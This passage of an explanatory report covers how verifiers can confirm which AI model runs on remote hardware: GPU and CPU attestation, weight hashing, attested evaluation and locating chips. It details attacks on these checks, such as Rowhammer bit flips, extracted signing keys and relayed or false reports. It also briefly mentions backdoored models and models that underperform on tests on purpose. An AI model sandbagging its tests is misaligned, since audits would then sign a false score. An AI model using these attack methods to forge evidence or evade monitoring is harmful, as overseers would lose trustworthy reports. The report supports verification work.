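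NVIDIA replied that it had reviewed the hypothetical scenarios and found nothing new to the industry. It also said that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says how well they work depends on how operators configure them. Two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered it fundamentally the same as other attacks in which a device reads or writes a computer's memory directly.

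NVIDIA's answer describes the technology fairly. A confidential virtual machine denies outside devices access to its private memory, and the GPU's firewall blocks the host from the protected region, so together they should stop this kind of attack. The CNN report does not describe a test against these protections, so the demonstration does not show that confidential computing failed. A remote verifier still has to find out whether the protections are on.

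Firmware attestation alone would not have revealed the change. Altering weights in memory leaves the GPU's firmware as it was, so reports taken before and after the attack could contain the same measurements. A verifier can reduce the risk by requiring evidence that confidential mode was on from the start. This evidence matters even if the operator is honest, because an outsider could alter the model without the operator knowing.

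### Faults in the memory itself

Stored weights can also change without any device or program writing to them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in closely packed rows. Accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip bits there from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000 workstation card. The project's website reports that one flipped bit cut a test model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

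*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two later attacks that went further, using changed bits in GPU memory to take control of the whole host computer. Both worked only with the IOMMU off, which is the hardware that limits the memory a device can reach. A third attack, published the same week, worked with the IOMMU on.

The usual defense is error correction, which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these cards it can repair one changed bit in a small block and detect two, but three can go undetected. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused far more bit changes than earlier attacks had. With error correction off, they counted between about 72,000 and 377,000 changed bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards. With it on, they could test only the A6000. They caused about one uncorrectable error an hour there, and they also gained full control of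 the host.

Lin and colleagues saw no changed bits on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in the chips that run most large models, such as the H100 and B200. They think later work might extend Rowhammer to newer GPUs. The attacker also has to run a program on the target GPU, which is easiest where several customers share one. An operator who controls the software has simpler ways to change a model, so Rowhammer is mainly a threat from other users.

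In August 2026, NVIDIA recommended turning on both error correction and the IOMMU, using data center products where security matters more, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. Watching for errors also has limits. Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that silent errors do not trigger the replacement of faulty memory rows.

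### What repeated checks would add

A verifier could request a fresh report every hour instead of only at start-up. This would help catch an operator who restarts the server with different firmware or with confidential mode off, as long as the change is still in place at the next check. Unpredictable timing makes it harder for the operator to restore the approved state just before a check. If checks arrive at random, averaging r per hour, and the operator runs the changed state for d hours, the chance that at least one check falls in that period is 1 − e^(−rd). For a two-hour change, that chance is 8 percent with checks averaging one a day and 86 percent with checks averaging one an hour.

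A continuous connection could cover the gaps between attestations. At start-up, the measured software would create a signing key that exists only in the confidential virtual machine's private memory, and the CPU's attestation report would authenticate the matching public key. The software would then sign a short message every few seconds. A restart would destroy the key, so the operator could not switch to another system and back without the verifier noticing. Legitimate restarts would also break the connection and require a new attestation.

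Neither method would reliably catch an attacker who took over approved software while it was running, since that attacker could keep the connection alive. Nor would either method reveal altered weights, because the GPU's report does not measure them. To detect altered weights, trusted software would have to hash them again during the run. Repeated hashing could catch both Eclypsium's kind of change and a lasting memory fault, but it could miss a change made and reversed between checks.

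Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's detailed profiling of GPU programs, according to the Blackwell benchmark, so that the profiler cannot leak protected data. A verifier who wants to use profiling to study a workload may therefore have to choose between profiling and isolation. Power readings were still available in the benchmark.

More checks will also produce more false alarms, like the ones NVIDIA traced to repaired memory. Checking the 10,000-GPU cluster every hour would generate 270,000 reports a day. If one in 100,000 failed for a harmless reason, the verifier would have to investigate two or three false alarms a day.

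## From a checked machine to a named model

A server can pass all the checks described so far and still run the wrong model, so the argument's fifth premise, that the checked software runs the named model, needs separate evidence.

Suppose an operator has two servers, each with one H100 in confidential mode. Both start a confidential virtual machine from the same image, which contains an operating system, a driver and a general-purpose program for serving models. The first server's disk holds M, which has 8 billion weights, and the second's holds a model with 1 billion. As explained earlier, the measurements in the two GPU reports will match. The measurements in the CPU reports will also match, because the launch measurement covers only the image, and the serving program reads the weights from disk later, as ordinary data.

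Building the weights into the image would make the two launch measurements differ, but it is often impractical. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) had to load the weights separately because their TEE could need several times as much memory as the size of the image.

### Tying the weights to the answers

Researchers have instead made the measured software measure the weights. Their designs differ in detail, but a complete version would work as follows:

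1. The CPU measures the image at launch. The image includes a loader, whose code the verifier or someone it trusts has read.
2. The loader copies the weights from disk into the virtual machine's private memory and hashes that copy.
3. The loader sends the same copy to the GPU by the encrypted route. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file a second time, the host could swap the file in between.
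4. The software creates a signing key that exists only in private memory.
5. It combines the weight hash, the matching public key, the GPU's report and the verifier's nonce into one hash, and puts this in the 64-byte space in the CPU's report. The CPU signs the report.
6. For each request, the software signs the question, the answer and the weight hash together.
7. The verifier checks the CPU's report, compares the weight hash with the one published for M, and uses the public key to check the signature on the answer.

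The second server now fails, because its loader reports the hash of the cheaper model. The operator could write a loader that reports M's hash and loads something else, but that would change the launch measurement. Signing the question together with the answer prevents the operator from presenting a genuine answer from M as the reply to a different question.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built on a server with Intel TDX and one H100. The system requests a new signed report from the CPU for each operation instead of using a separate signing key. Hashing Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model of about 15 GB, took 27 seconds, and obtaining the signed evidence from both chips took less than one. With both steps, a single answer took 43 seconds instead of 15. A session of 50 questions needed only one hash of the weights and took 256 seconds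 instead of 227, or 13 percent longer.

A server that runs for weeks can spread the work of hashing the weights over many answers. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the software hashes the weights once at startup and refers to that hash in the evidence for every later answer. The hash therefore does not cover later changes to the weights in memory.

### Merkle trees and faster hashing

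At the speed Chantasantitam and colleagues measured, hashing a 140 GB model would take about four minutes. That is tolerable at startup but awkward if an operator starts many servers a day or a verifier wants to repeat the hash during a run. Each step of an ordinary hash function needs the result of the previous one, so a GPU can't split the work across its thousands of cores.

A Merkle tree removes this restriction. Take a file split into four blocks, B₁ to B₄, and write H for the hash function. The computer calculates:

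- h₁ = H(B₁), h₂ = H(B₂), h₃ = H(B₃) and h₄ = H(B₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The root identifies the whole file, since a change to any block changes the root. Four cores can calculate the first four hashes at the same time. If someone retrains the model and only B₃ changes, the computer recalculates only h₃, h₃₄ and the root, three hashes instead of seven. The tree also lets an operator prove that B₃ belongs to the file without revealing the other blocks. The operator supplies B₃, h₄ and h₁₂, and the verifier calculates the root from them.

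The savings grow with file size. A 140 GB model has about 17 million blocks of 8,192 bytes, but updating one block takes only about 26 hashes. The publisher and verifier must agree on the block size, the order of the layers and the hash function, because changing any of these gives a different root for the same weights.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, use Merkle trees to move the hashing onto the GPU. If a model is too big for the GPU's memory, their software loads it in chunks, hashes each chunk, and builds the tree from the hashes. Several GPUs can each hash part of a model. Versions of a model that have most weights in common can share the matching branches of the tree, so only the changed parts need new hashes.

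Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, say that this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from several minutes on a CPU to seconds. They also report that it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than 1,000 GB per second. A high-end GPU can read its own memory that fast, but the weights must first arrive over the link from the CPU. They give that link's speed as 32 GB per second, so 100 GB takes at least three seconds to arrive. In the Blackwell benchmark described earlier, the encrypted link carried only about 10 GB per second. If the hashing is as fast as they report, it would add little to the time an operator already spends loading the model.

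This speed is not yet available with proof that a remote verifier can check. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation as a future capability that depends on TDX Connect, Intel's implementation of the TDISP standard.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports more detailed measurements, though on smaller models. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. The paper's fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU in most tests, depending on the model and the hash function. The gain was smaller for the widely used SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The method also hashes the layers in place in GPU memory, which took 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, compared with 8.6 GB for a method that first copied all the layers into one block.

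Sentry protects an honest user from a model that someone altered before it reached the GPU. It assumes that the person running the check is trustworthy, so a verifier who distrusts the operator would need the hashing code to run inside a TEE. Gan and Ghodsi suggest combining Sentry with a TEE.

### What counts as the same model

Before comparing hashes, the parties have to agree on what they are identifying. Two servers run the same model if they have:

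- the same weights, in the same number format and including any additions;
- the same architecture, meaning the calculation that the code performs on the weights, with any constants that it uses;
- the same tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered tokens that the model processes.

A model's identity is the set of hashes of these three things. Users also care about the service built around the model. Two services are the same only if they run the same model with the same system prompt (the text the operator puts before the user's question), compiled code, settings for choosing each word, and rules for routing requests.

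An operator can change a service in ways that affect these hashes very differently.

| Change | Does the hash of the original weights reveal it? | Is it still the same model? | What else needs measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | No | Yes, with different instructions | The prompt |
| Added adapter | No, if the adapter is a separate file | No | The adapter |
| Lower numerical precision | Yes, unless the software rounds the weights after hashing them | No | The number format and the conversion |
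| Different compiler | No | Yes, but some answers may differ | The compiled code |
| Hidden router | No | Not for every answer | The router, and which model gave each answer |

A system prompt can make a helpful model evasive without changing its weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the signed evidence ties each output to the prompt as well as to the model and the inputs. An operator that wants to keep its prompt secret could publish only the prompt's hash. Users could then tell when the prompt changed, but they couldn't read it.

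*Sable* (2026) handles hidden prompts more strictly. It describes a way to prove mathematically that a given model produced a given output, without trusting a chip. The client must receive the whole sequence of tokens, including any system prompt, and rejects a proof that covers a hidden prefix. The publisher must also release a hash of all the constants outside the weights. For now, the method suits only open-weight models, because the proofs reveal internal values and a provider that used it for a closed model would end up publishing that model.

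An **adapter** is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without changing the original file. A loader that hashes only the original file would miss the adapter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids this by hashing the original weights and the adapter together.

Rounding the weights to lower precision changes every hash, even if the operator made the copy honestly from M and told its customers. Schnabl and colleagues propose making the copy inside a TEE, which then publishes a signed statement linking the hash of M to the hash of the rounded version. Chantasantitam and colleagues attested to such a conversion for Llama-3.1-8B, which took 813 seconds, compared with 774 without attestation.

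The signed statement proves where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Schnabl and colleagues scored a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B at 51.4 percent and a 16-bit version at 58.9 percent, although the two runs also allowed different lengths of text. They suggest that an audit of the rounded model can stand in for an audit of the original. Their scores are a reason for caution, and a careful verifier would ask the operator to serve the exact version the auditor tested.

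A new compiler can change a model's answers by changing the order in which numbers are added. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, which affects the rest of the answer. The launch measurement covers the compiled code if the image includes it. If the software compiles some of its code while running, the verifier has to trust the image's compiler and its settings.

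A **router** sends each request to one of several models. Apple's Siri does this openly. According to The Next Web, Apple now divides requests among three tiers: simple tasks stay on the user's device, and the most demanding features use a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. An operator could do the same secretly and send only difficult questions to M. A startup report that lists M's hash would then be accurate but misleading. The software therefore has to sign each answer together with the hash of the model that produced it, and the verifier has to check that the software does this correctly.

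A hash has to be compared with a reference value. Anyone can calculate that value for an open-weight model by downloading the weights. For a closed model, the developer supplies the reference hash, and outsiders have only the developer's word that it belongs to the product sold as M. The hash can still show that a reseller serves the same weights as the developer, or that the weights have not changed since an evaluation.

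### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The largest public example of software attestation for AI is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too complex for an iPhone or Mac to handle. Apple designed PCC to protect users' data rather than to prove which model is running, but many of the steps are the same.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers run only code that Apple has signed and that the hardware has measured. They have no remote login and cannot compile new code while running. Apple publishes the measurements of all this code in a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The user's device encrypts a request so that only servers whose measurements match a logged release can read it. The device makes this comparison automatically, so ordinary users benefit without having to understand attestation.

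The public log also makes it hard to target one person with altered software. A user's device would accept the altered version only if Apple had put that version's measurements in the log, where researchers could find them.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download the compiled software for each release, and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple has also published the source code of some important parts of the software. It offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on the servers, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

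These checks have two gaps for someone interested in the model. First, researchers can run the software only with demonstration models, so they can study how PCC handles data but not how Apple's production weights behave. Apple says the same integrity protection covers code and model files, which should stop someone from swapping the weights on a server. Second, Apple logs a release's measurements before it publishes the software. It promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it, so a release may serve users for weeks before anyone outside Apple can inspect it.

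For its first two years, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that PCC would also run on Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that this version combines NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, Intel CPUs with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), Apple says its requirements have not changed, including the requirement that outsiders can verify the software.

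The expansion shows that a large consumer service can use the chips that verifiers of AI workloads would rely on. It also makes Apple the kind of customer that confidential computing was designed for. Users now depend on Apple and on the security of Intel's, NVIDIA's and Google's hardware.

### Attested serving elsewhere

Researchers have built attested systems for open-weight models too. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype that runs AI agents on Intel TDX and an H100 so that regulators can monitor them. Before the agent starts a task, the system lists the actions the task should need. A monitor inside the TEE then compares each action with the list and blocks any that don't match. The signed record includes a hash of the weights, the agent's actions and the monitor's decisions. Producing this evidence added less than 1 percent to the running time.

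Several regulators can check the same record without trusting each other or the operator. Because the models are public, regulators can also download the weights and calculate the hash themselves. They still can't assume that all the monitor's decisions are correct, because another AI model judges whether an action complies with privacy law, and a signature shows only that this model reached its verdict.

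Companies can already get similar components. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that protects a developer's model on someone else's machines by releasing the decryption key only after attestation. For a buyer, the release of M's key is weaker evidence than a signed answer, because it shows that an approved server was able to load M, but the server may have answered with another model.

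Most users of large commercial models have had no such evidence. When Apple introduced PCC, it said that no widely deployed method let a user's device confirm which software a cloud AI service was running. Apple was promoting its own product, but the description fitted the ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at the time, which gave users the model's name without a signed hash of its weights. Some developers have since explored the technology. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Anthropic and Pattern Labs on running models in confidential virtual machines.

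Missing technology explains only part of this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and finds that fifteen are based on commercial technology already in production. But this finding assumes that the company serving the model cooperates. Ansari includes lying about which model is deployed among the threats, and rates none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that serves a model itself.

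### Attested evaluation

A buyer who knows which model is running may also want to know how it performed in a safety test. Usually the developer has to give the auditor access to the model, or the auditor has to give the developer the test questions. The developer may fear that its weights will leak, and the auditor may fear that the developer will train the model on the questions. Either way, the public has to trust whoever reports the score.

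Schnabl and colleagues propose running the test inside a TEE that neither side can look into. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The TEE starts from a published image and creates an encryption key. Its attestation report covers both.
2. The developer checks the report and sends the encrypted weights. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the test code from interfering with the measurements.
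4. The TEE signs a statement containing the hash of the model, the hashes of the test code and questions, and the score. It publishes the statement in a transparency log.
5. When the model goes into service, another TEE reads the log and refuses to load weights with a different hash. Each user receives a signed answer that refers to the model and its score.

The final step links the tested model to the one being sold. Without it, a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one.

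The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without GPU access, so Schnabl and colleagues used the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic conversations. The system produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
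| CPU with the TEE | $5.80 |
| CPU without the TEE, same number of cores | $2.61 |
| GPU without a TEE | $0.12 |

At the prices in the table, the attested test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Schnabl and colleagues give the ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the CPU run without the TEE. They expected that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

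Chantasantitam and colleagues used such a GPU and found a much smaller overhead. Their evaluation of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU took 7.93 minutes with the signed evidence and 7.73 minutes without it. The evidence added about half a minute to a two-hour translation test. Every run used confidential mode, so these comparisons don't measure the overhead of confidential mode itself. The models had at most 8 billion weights and fitted on a single GPU. A much larger model would need several GPUs, and the evidence would have to cover all of them.

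The evidence also has to identify the test questions, which is harder if the dataset is too big for protected memory. The program then reads records from an untrusted disk, often in random order, and an ordinary hash would depend on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record dᵢ together with its position i, and multiply the results:

MSH = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

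Here q is a large prime number, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the records can be read in random order. Replacing a record or swapping two of them changes the result. Processing each record this way takes about 2.3 milliseconds, which lengthened the MMLU evaluation from 7.8 to 8.8 minutes.

Attested evaluation makes it hard to lie about a score, but it can't make a poor test informative. The parties also have to trust the maker of the TEE, which in the prototype was Amazon. They could repeat the test on TEEs from several makers, so that a false result would require more than one TEE to fail. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one of these TEEs could then leak the weights or the questions.

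### Identity and behavior

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, such as which internal patterns make it refuse a request or lie. They usually work on a copy of the weights in a laboratory. A signed weight hash can show that the deployed model has the same weights as their copy. If the number format, adapters and system prompt also match, their findings should apply to the deployed model.

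Researchers cannot learn what the weights do from their hash. A signed record of the training run could help show where the weights came from, but researchers would still have to examine the model itself.

Gan and Ghodsi describe backdoored models, which behave normally until the input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. If the attacker adds the backdoor before the developer publishes the reference hash, the hash will match the backdoored model, which will pass every identity check. Some models also deliberately do worse when tested, which Schnabl and colleagues mention as a challenge for audits. In that case, the TEE would accurately record and sign a score that understates what the model can do.

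Interpretability tools might find some hidden behaviors that ordinary tests miss, and a TEE could let researchers use these tools on closed models. Chantasantitam and colleagues say others can extend their system by adding a script for each new property they want to measure. An interpretability test could be one of these scripts, and the signed result would show that it ran on the deployed weights and found, say, no sign of a backdoor. How much to trust that result depends on how often the test finds backdoors that researchers have planted, and a chip cannot attest to that detection rate.

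## When the operator holds the machine: forged reports, relayed reports and location

A signed hash of the weights identifies a model only if the report comes from the machine doing the work and nobody has tampered with that machine. This is the argument's sixth premise, and it is hard to support with chip features alone because vendors designed those features for customers who trust the facility where the machine is kept.

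### What vendors leave out

Vendors publish threat models that list the attacks their products should withstand. AMD (2020) says SEV-SNP can protect data from someone who removes the memory chips and analyzes them offline. AMD excludes attacks on the memory connections of a running machine, describing them as very complex and needing significant local access and resources. Intel likewise says its memory encryption does not protect against someone who attaches a device to those connections.

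NVIDIA divides physical attacks into basic ones, which its GPUs should withstand, and sophisticated ones, which are out of scope. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, define protection against basic attacks as preventing devices attached to the PCIe or memory connections from leaking data or code. But they leave the confidential virtual machine's memory to the CPU vendor, and Intel and AMD both exclude attacks by devices attached to that memory. NVIDIA's stated goal therefore depends on a protection that neither CPU vendor offers.

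These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud customer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes the armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centers. An intruder would have to bring equipment past these, attach it to a live server and get the data out, probably with help from staff who might report the attempt. The cloud company would also lose business if customers found out.

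An operator that owns the building also employs the guards, and it can open its own servers at any time with staff it has chosen. If that operator is the verifier's adversary, the attacks that vendors exclude are among the easiest for it to attempt.

### Forged, relayed and false reports

A report is forged if someone signs it with a key extracted from its chip. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the signing keys behind Intel's attestation reports. It requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. Once a key has been extracted, a valid signature no longer assures a verifier that the report came from a TEE. According to a forum post, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

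The vendors did not change their position. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the attack also exposes encrypted data on its processors and says the company plans no mitigations. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. The publication found no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside research.

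AMD sometimes fixes problems that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that also needs physical access. The company released firmware updates for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defense. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the weakness is in the memory encryption hardware. According to the forum post, no microcode update can remove it, so affected processors will have it for as long as they are in use.

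A relayed report is genuine but comes from a machine other than the one doing the work. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden analyzed attested connections, in which a client checks a server's report while setting up an encrypted link. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker who controls a compromised machine and can redirect the connection can make a client check one server and send its data to another.

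The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity and affects products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. SC Media mentions no fix from either company, but says an IETF working group is adding formal verification, a mathematical check of the protocol, to its standards process.

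A report can also be false even when the right machine sent it and its key never left the chip, if the platform starts without its protections properly in place but reports that they are. Researchers at ETH Zurich found such a flaw in AMD SEV-SNP, CVE-2025-54510. An attacker needs administrative control of the host, including its boot firmware, but no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attacker could read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and make a malicious image pass as a trusted one.

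AMD treats the host's boot firmware as untrusted, so this attack was within its threat model, and the company fixed the vulnerability. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the updates for each processor series and the lowest security version that a verifier should accept in a report. AMD derives the signing key partly from the firmware version, so a server with old firmware should not be able to sign reports as if it were patched.

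The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD released most of the server updates in November and December but did not publish its advisory until April 2026. During those eight months, a verifier outside the small group that knew of the flaw had no reason to raise its minimum version.

### What one escaped key does to confidence

An escaped key makes a valid report weaker evidence, because a cheating operator may be able to produce one too. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the operator is cheating. An honest operator always produces a valid report. A cheating operator can do so only with an escaped key that the verifier still accepts, and let k be the probability that it has one. After the verifier receives a valid report, the probability that the operator is cheating is:

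0.2k / (0.2k + 0.8)

If k is 1 percent, the report lowers the probability of cheating from 20 percent to about 0.25 percent. If k is 50 percent, the probability falls only to 11 percent. If the operator certainly has a key, the probability stays at 20 percent because the report gives the verifier no information.

The right value of k depends mostly on who has access to the machine. If a customer is worried about one dishonest administrator in a guarded data center, k may be small. If the operator owns servers with an affected processor and has a strong motive to cheat, the verifier should assume k is close to 100 percent.

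TEE.fail extracted keys from CPUs, not GPUs, and NVIDIA says that during manufacture it destroys every copy of each GPU's private identity key except the one in the GPU. But GPU confidential computing also depends on the CPU's TEE, and SecurityWeek reports that the attack breaks GPU attestation too.

A stolen CPU key would also defeat the method described earlier for identifying a model. An operator with the key could write a report that contains M's hash and the operator's own public key, then sign answers from any model on an ordinary computer. Customers would see a valid signature on every answer.

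The number of machines an operator can impersonate with one stolen key depends on the verifier's records. A buyer who accepts a report from any genuine chip could receive forged reports for a whole fleet, all signed with the same key. A verifier who has a list of the operator's processors and expects a separate report from each would notice the repeated key. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) suggests a public register of attestation keys so that verifiers can spot duplicates.

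Such a list slows cheating but does not stop an operator that can open every server. In the cluster of 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, if each server needs one key and extracting a key takes 15 minutes, a single team could collect all 1,250 keys in about 313 hours, or 13 days around the clock.

### How far revocation helps

Revoking a stolen key's certificate helps only after someone discovers the theft. An outside thief might reveal it by selling the key or using it carelessly, but an operator that extracted a key from its own server has a strong reason to hide it. Even after the theft is discovered, the verifier may not know when it happened, and would then have to doubt every earlier report signed with that key.

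The vendor could instead revoke the keys of every processor with the weakness. According to the forum post, TEE.fail affects every Intel processor with TDX since the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable. Revoking all those keys would cut off honest operators along with dishonest ones and leave verifiers with no TDX reports from existing machines.

Revoking a stolen key and resetting the processor to give it a new identity restore confidence only if the attacker can no longer reach the processor. A cloud company that found an intruder's device in a server could remove the device, reset the processor and have its new identity certified. The old key would then be useless to the intruder. But an operator that stole the key from its own machine still has the machine, and can repeat the extraction after the reset. The verifier therefore needs evidence of where the machine is and who can open it.

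### Tying a workload to a known data center

Rezabek and colleagues propose getting this evidence from the company that runs the data center. Their design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), combines the CPU's report with a second report from the server's TPM. On a server whose host software the tenant controls, it works as follows:

1. The cloud company certifies the key of the TPM in each of its servers. The certificate vouches that the server is in its data center.
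2. At start-up, the TPM records measurements of the server's firmware and host software.
3. The host runs a software TPM for the confidential virtual machine. The software TPM can use its signing key only if the hardware TPM's measurements match the approved host software.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts the hash of the matching public key in the CPU's report.
5. The verifier checks the signatures, nonces and certificates of both reports. It also checks that the hash is correct and that the measurements covered by both reports agree.

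The certificate and the hash of the key tie the evidence to one server. This is meant to stop an operator from running the workload in its own building and submitting a TPM report from an honest cloud server. Comparing measurements would not be enough, because two servers with the same software have the same measurements.

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud. Of the five providers they surveyed, it was the only one that supported both this arrangement and a simpler one in which the provider manages the host. Collecting and comparing the reports took about 0.6 seconds, which is acceptable for a check made at the start of a session. They also proved mathematically that the design ties the workload to a certified server, assuming nobody tampers with the hardware or forges the CPU's signature.

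That assumption leaves a possible gap after an attack like TEE.fail. Someone with a stolen CPU key could rent an honest cloud server, use its TPM, and put the hash of that server's key in a forged CPU report. To rule this out, the verifier would also need to know which processor is in which server.

Intel has designed a way for owners to supply part of this information. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a processor with a particular identity belongs to a named owner. If a key were stolen from a processor in someone's garage, that processor's identity would be missing from the cloud company's statements. Adoption is at an early stage. In the post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool for preparing these statements. So far,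 the tool only extracts the identities.

An endorsement shows that a processor was in the company's inventory at the time of signing. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data center operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building, and the machine would keep passing checks until the endorsement expired or the company updated its records. If endorsements lasted 30 days, the operator could have almost a month, which is ample time to extract a key.

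Both methods rely on the data center company being a neutral third party that would lose more from a scandal than it could gain by cheating. This assumption is plausible if an AI developer rents servers from a large cloud company and a customer wants to check the developer. It fails if the developer owns the data center, as several of the largest AI companies do, because the operator would then be certifying itself. It also fails for verification between states if a government can order a data center company to cooperate in secret.

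An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that particular hardware is in a particular provider's possession. The forum post notes that this requires checking every CPU, which does not scale well. This method might still suit an international agreement, since inspectors would visit the sites anyway and would not have to rely on the operator's word.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

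A verifier can also measure how far away a chip is. It places a trusted computer, called a landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most this far away:

distance = 300 × t / 2 = 150 × t kilometers

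Signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is usually shorter than the one calculated using the full speed of light. A cautious verifier still uses the full speed, because the operator might have a faster radio link.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 15 km | 10 km |
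| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 100 ms | 15,000 km | 10,000 km |

An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but it cannot make the chip seem nearer. A 4-millisecond reply to a landmark in Frankfurt shows that the chip is within 600 kilometers of the landmark, a circle that includes Paris and Milan. Replies to several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

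Timing an ordinary attestation report cannot show where a chip is, because t includes the chip's own processing time. In Rezabek and colleagues' tests, a hardware TPM took about 0.55 seconds to produce a signed report. Light could travel 82,500 kilometers and back in that time, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, so the measurement would not rule out any location. The verifier could subtract the chip's usual processing time, but every millisecond of uncertainty would add 150 kilometers to the chip's possible distance. A better design would have the chip prepare a secret in advance, use it to answer the challenge within microseconds, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

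Even then, the method is better at identifying a region than a building. Moving a chip one kilometer changes the round-trip time by about 7 microseconds, and delays on the public internet vary by much more. Rezabek and colleagues criticize earlier delay-based proposals for this kind of inaccuracy. A landmark inside the data center would help, but someone would have to protect it from the operator.

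A fast reply also shows only where the key is. If someone has extracted the key from the chip, an ordinary computer near the landmark can answer. Even if the key is still in the chip, the operator can leave that chip in the approved city to answer and run the workload elsewhere. Timing can expose a relay between distant sites, which is why Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach count it among DCEA's defenses, but it would probably miss a relay between two halls of the same data center. Delay measurements are therefore more useful for finding exported chips, which is the purpose of the Chip Security Act, than for checking what a chip computes.

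### Seals, cameras and enclosures

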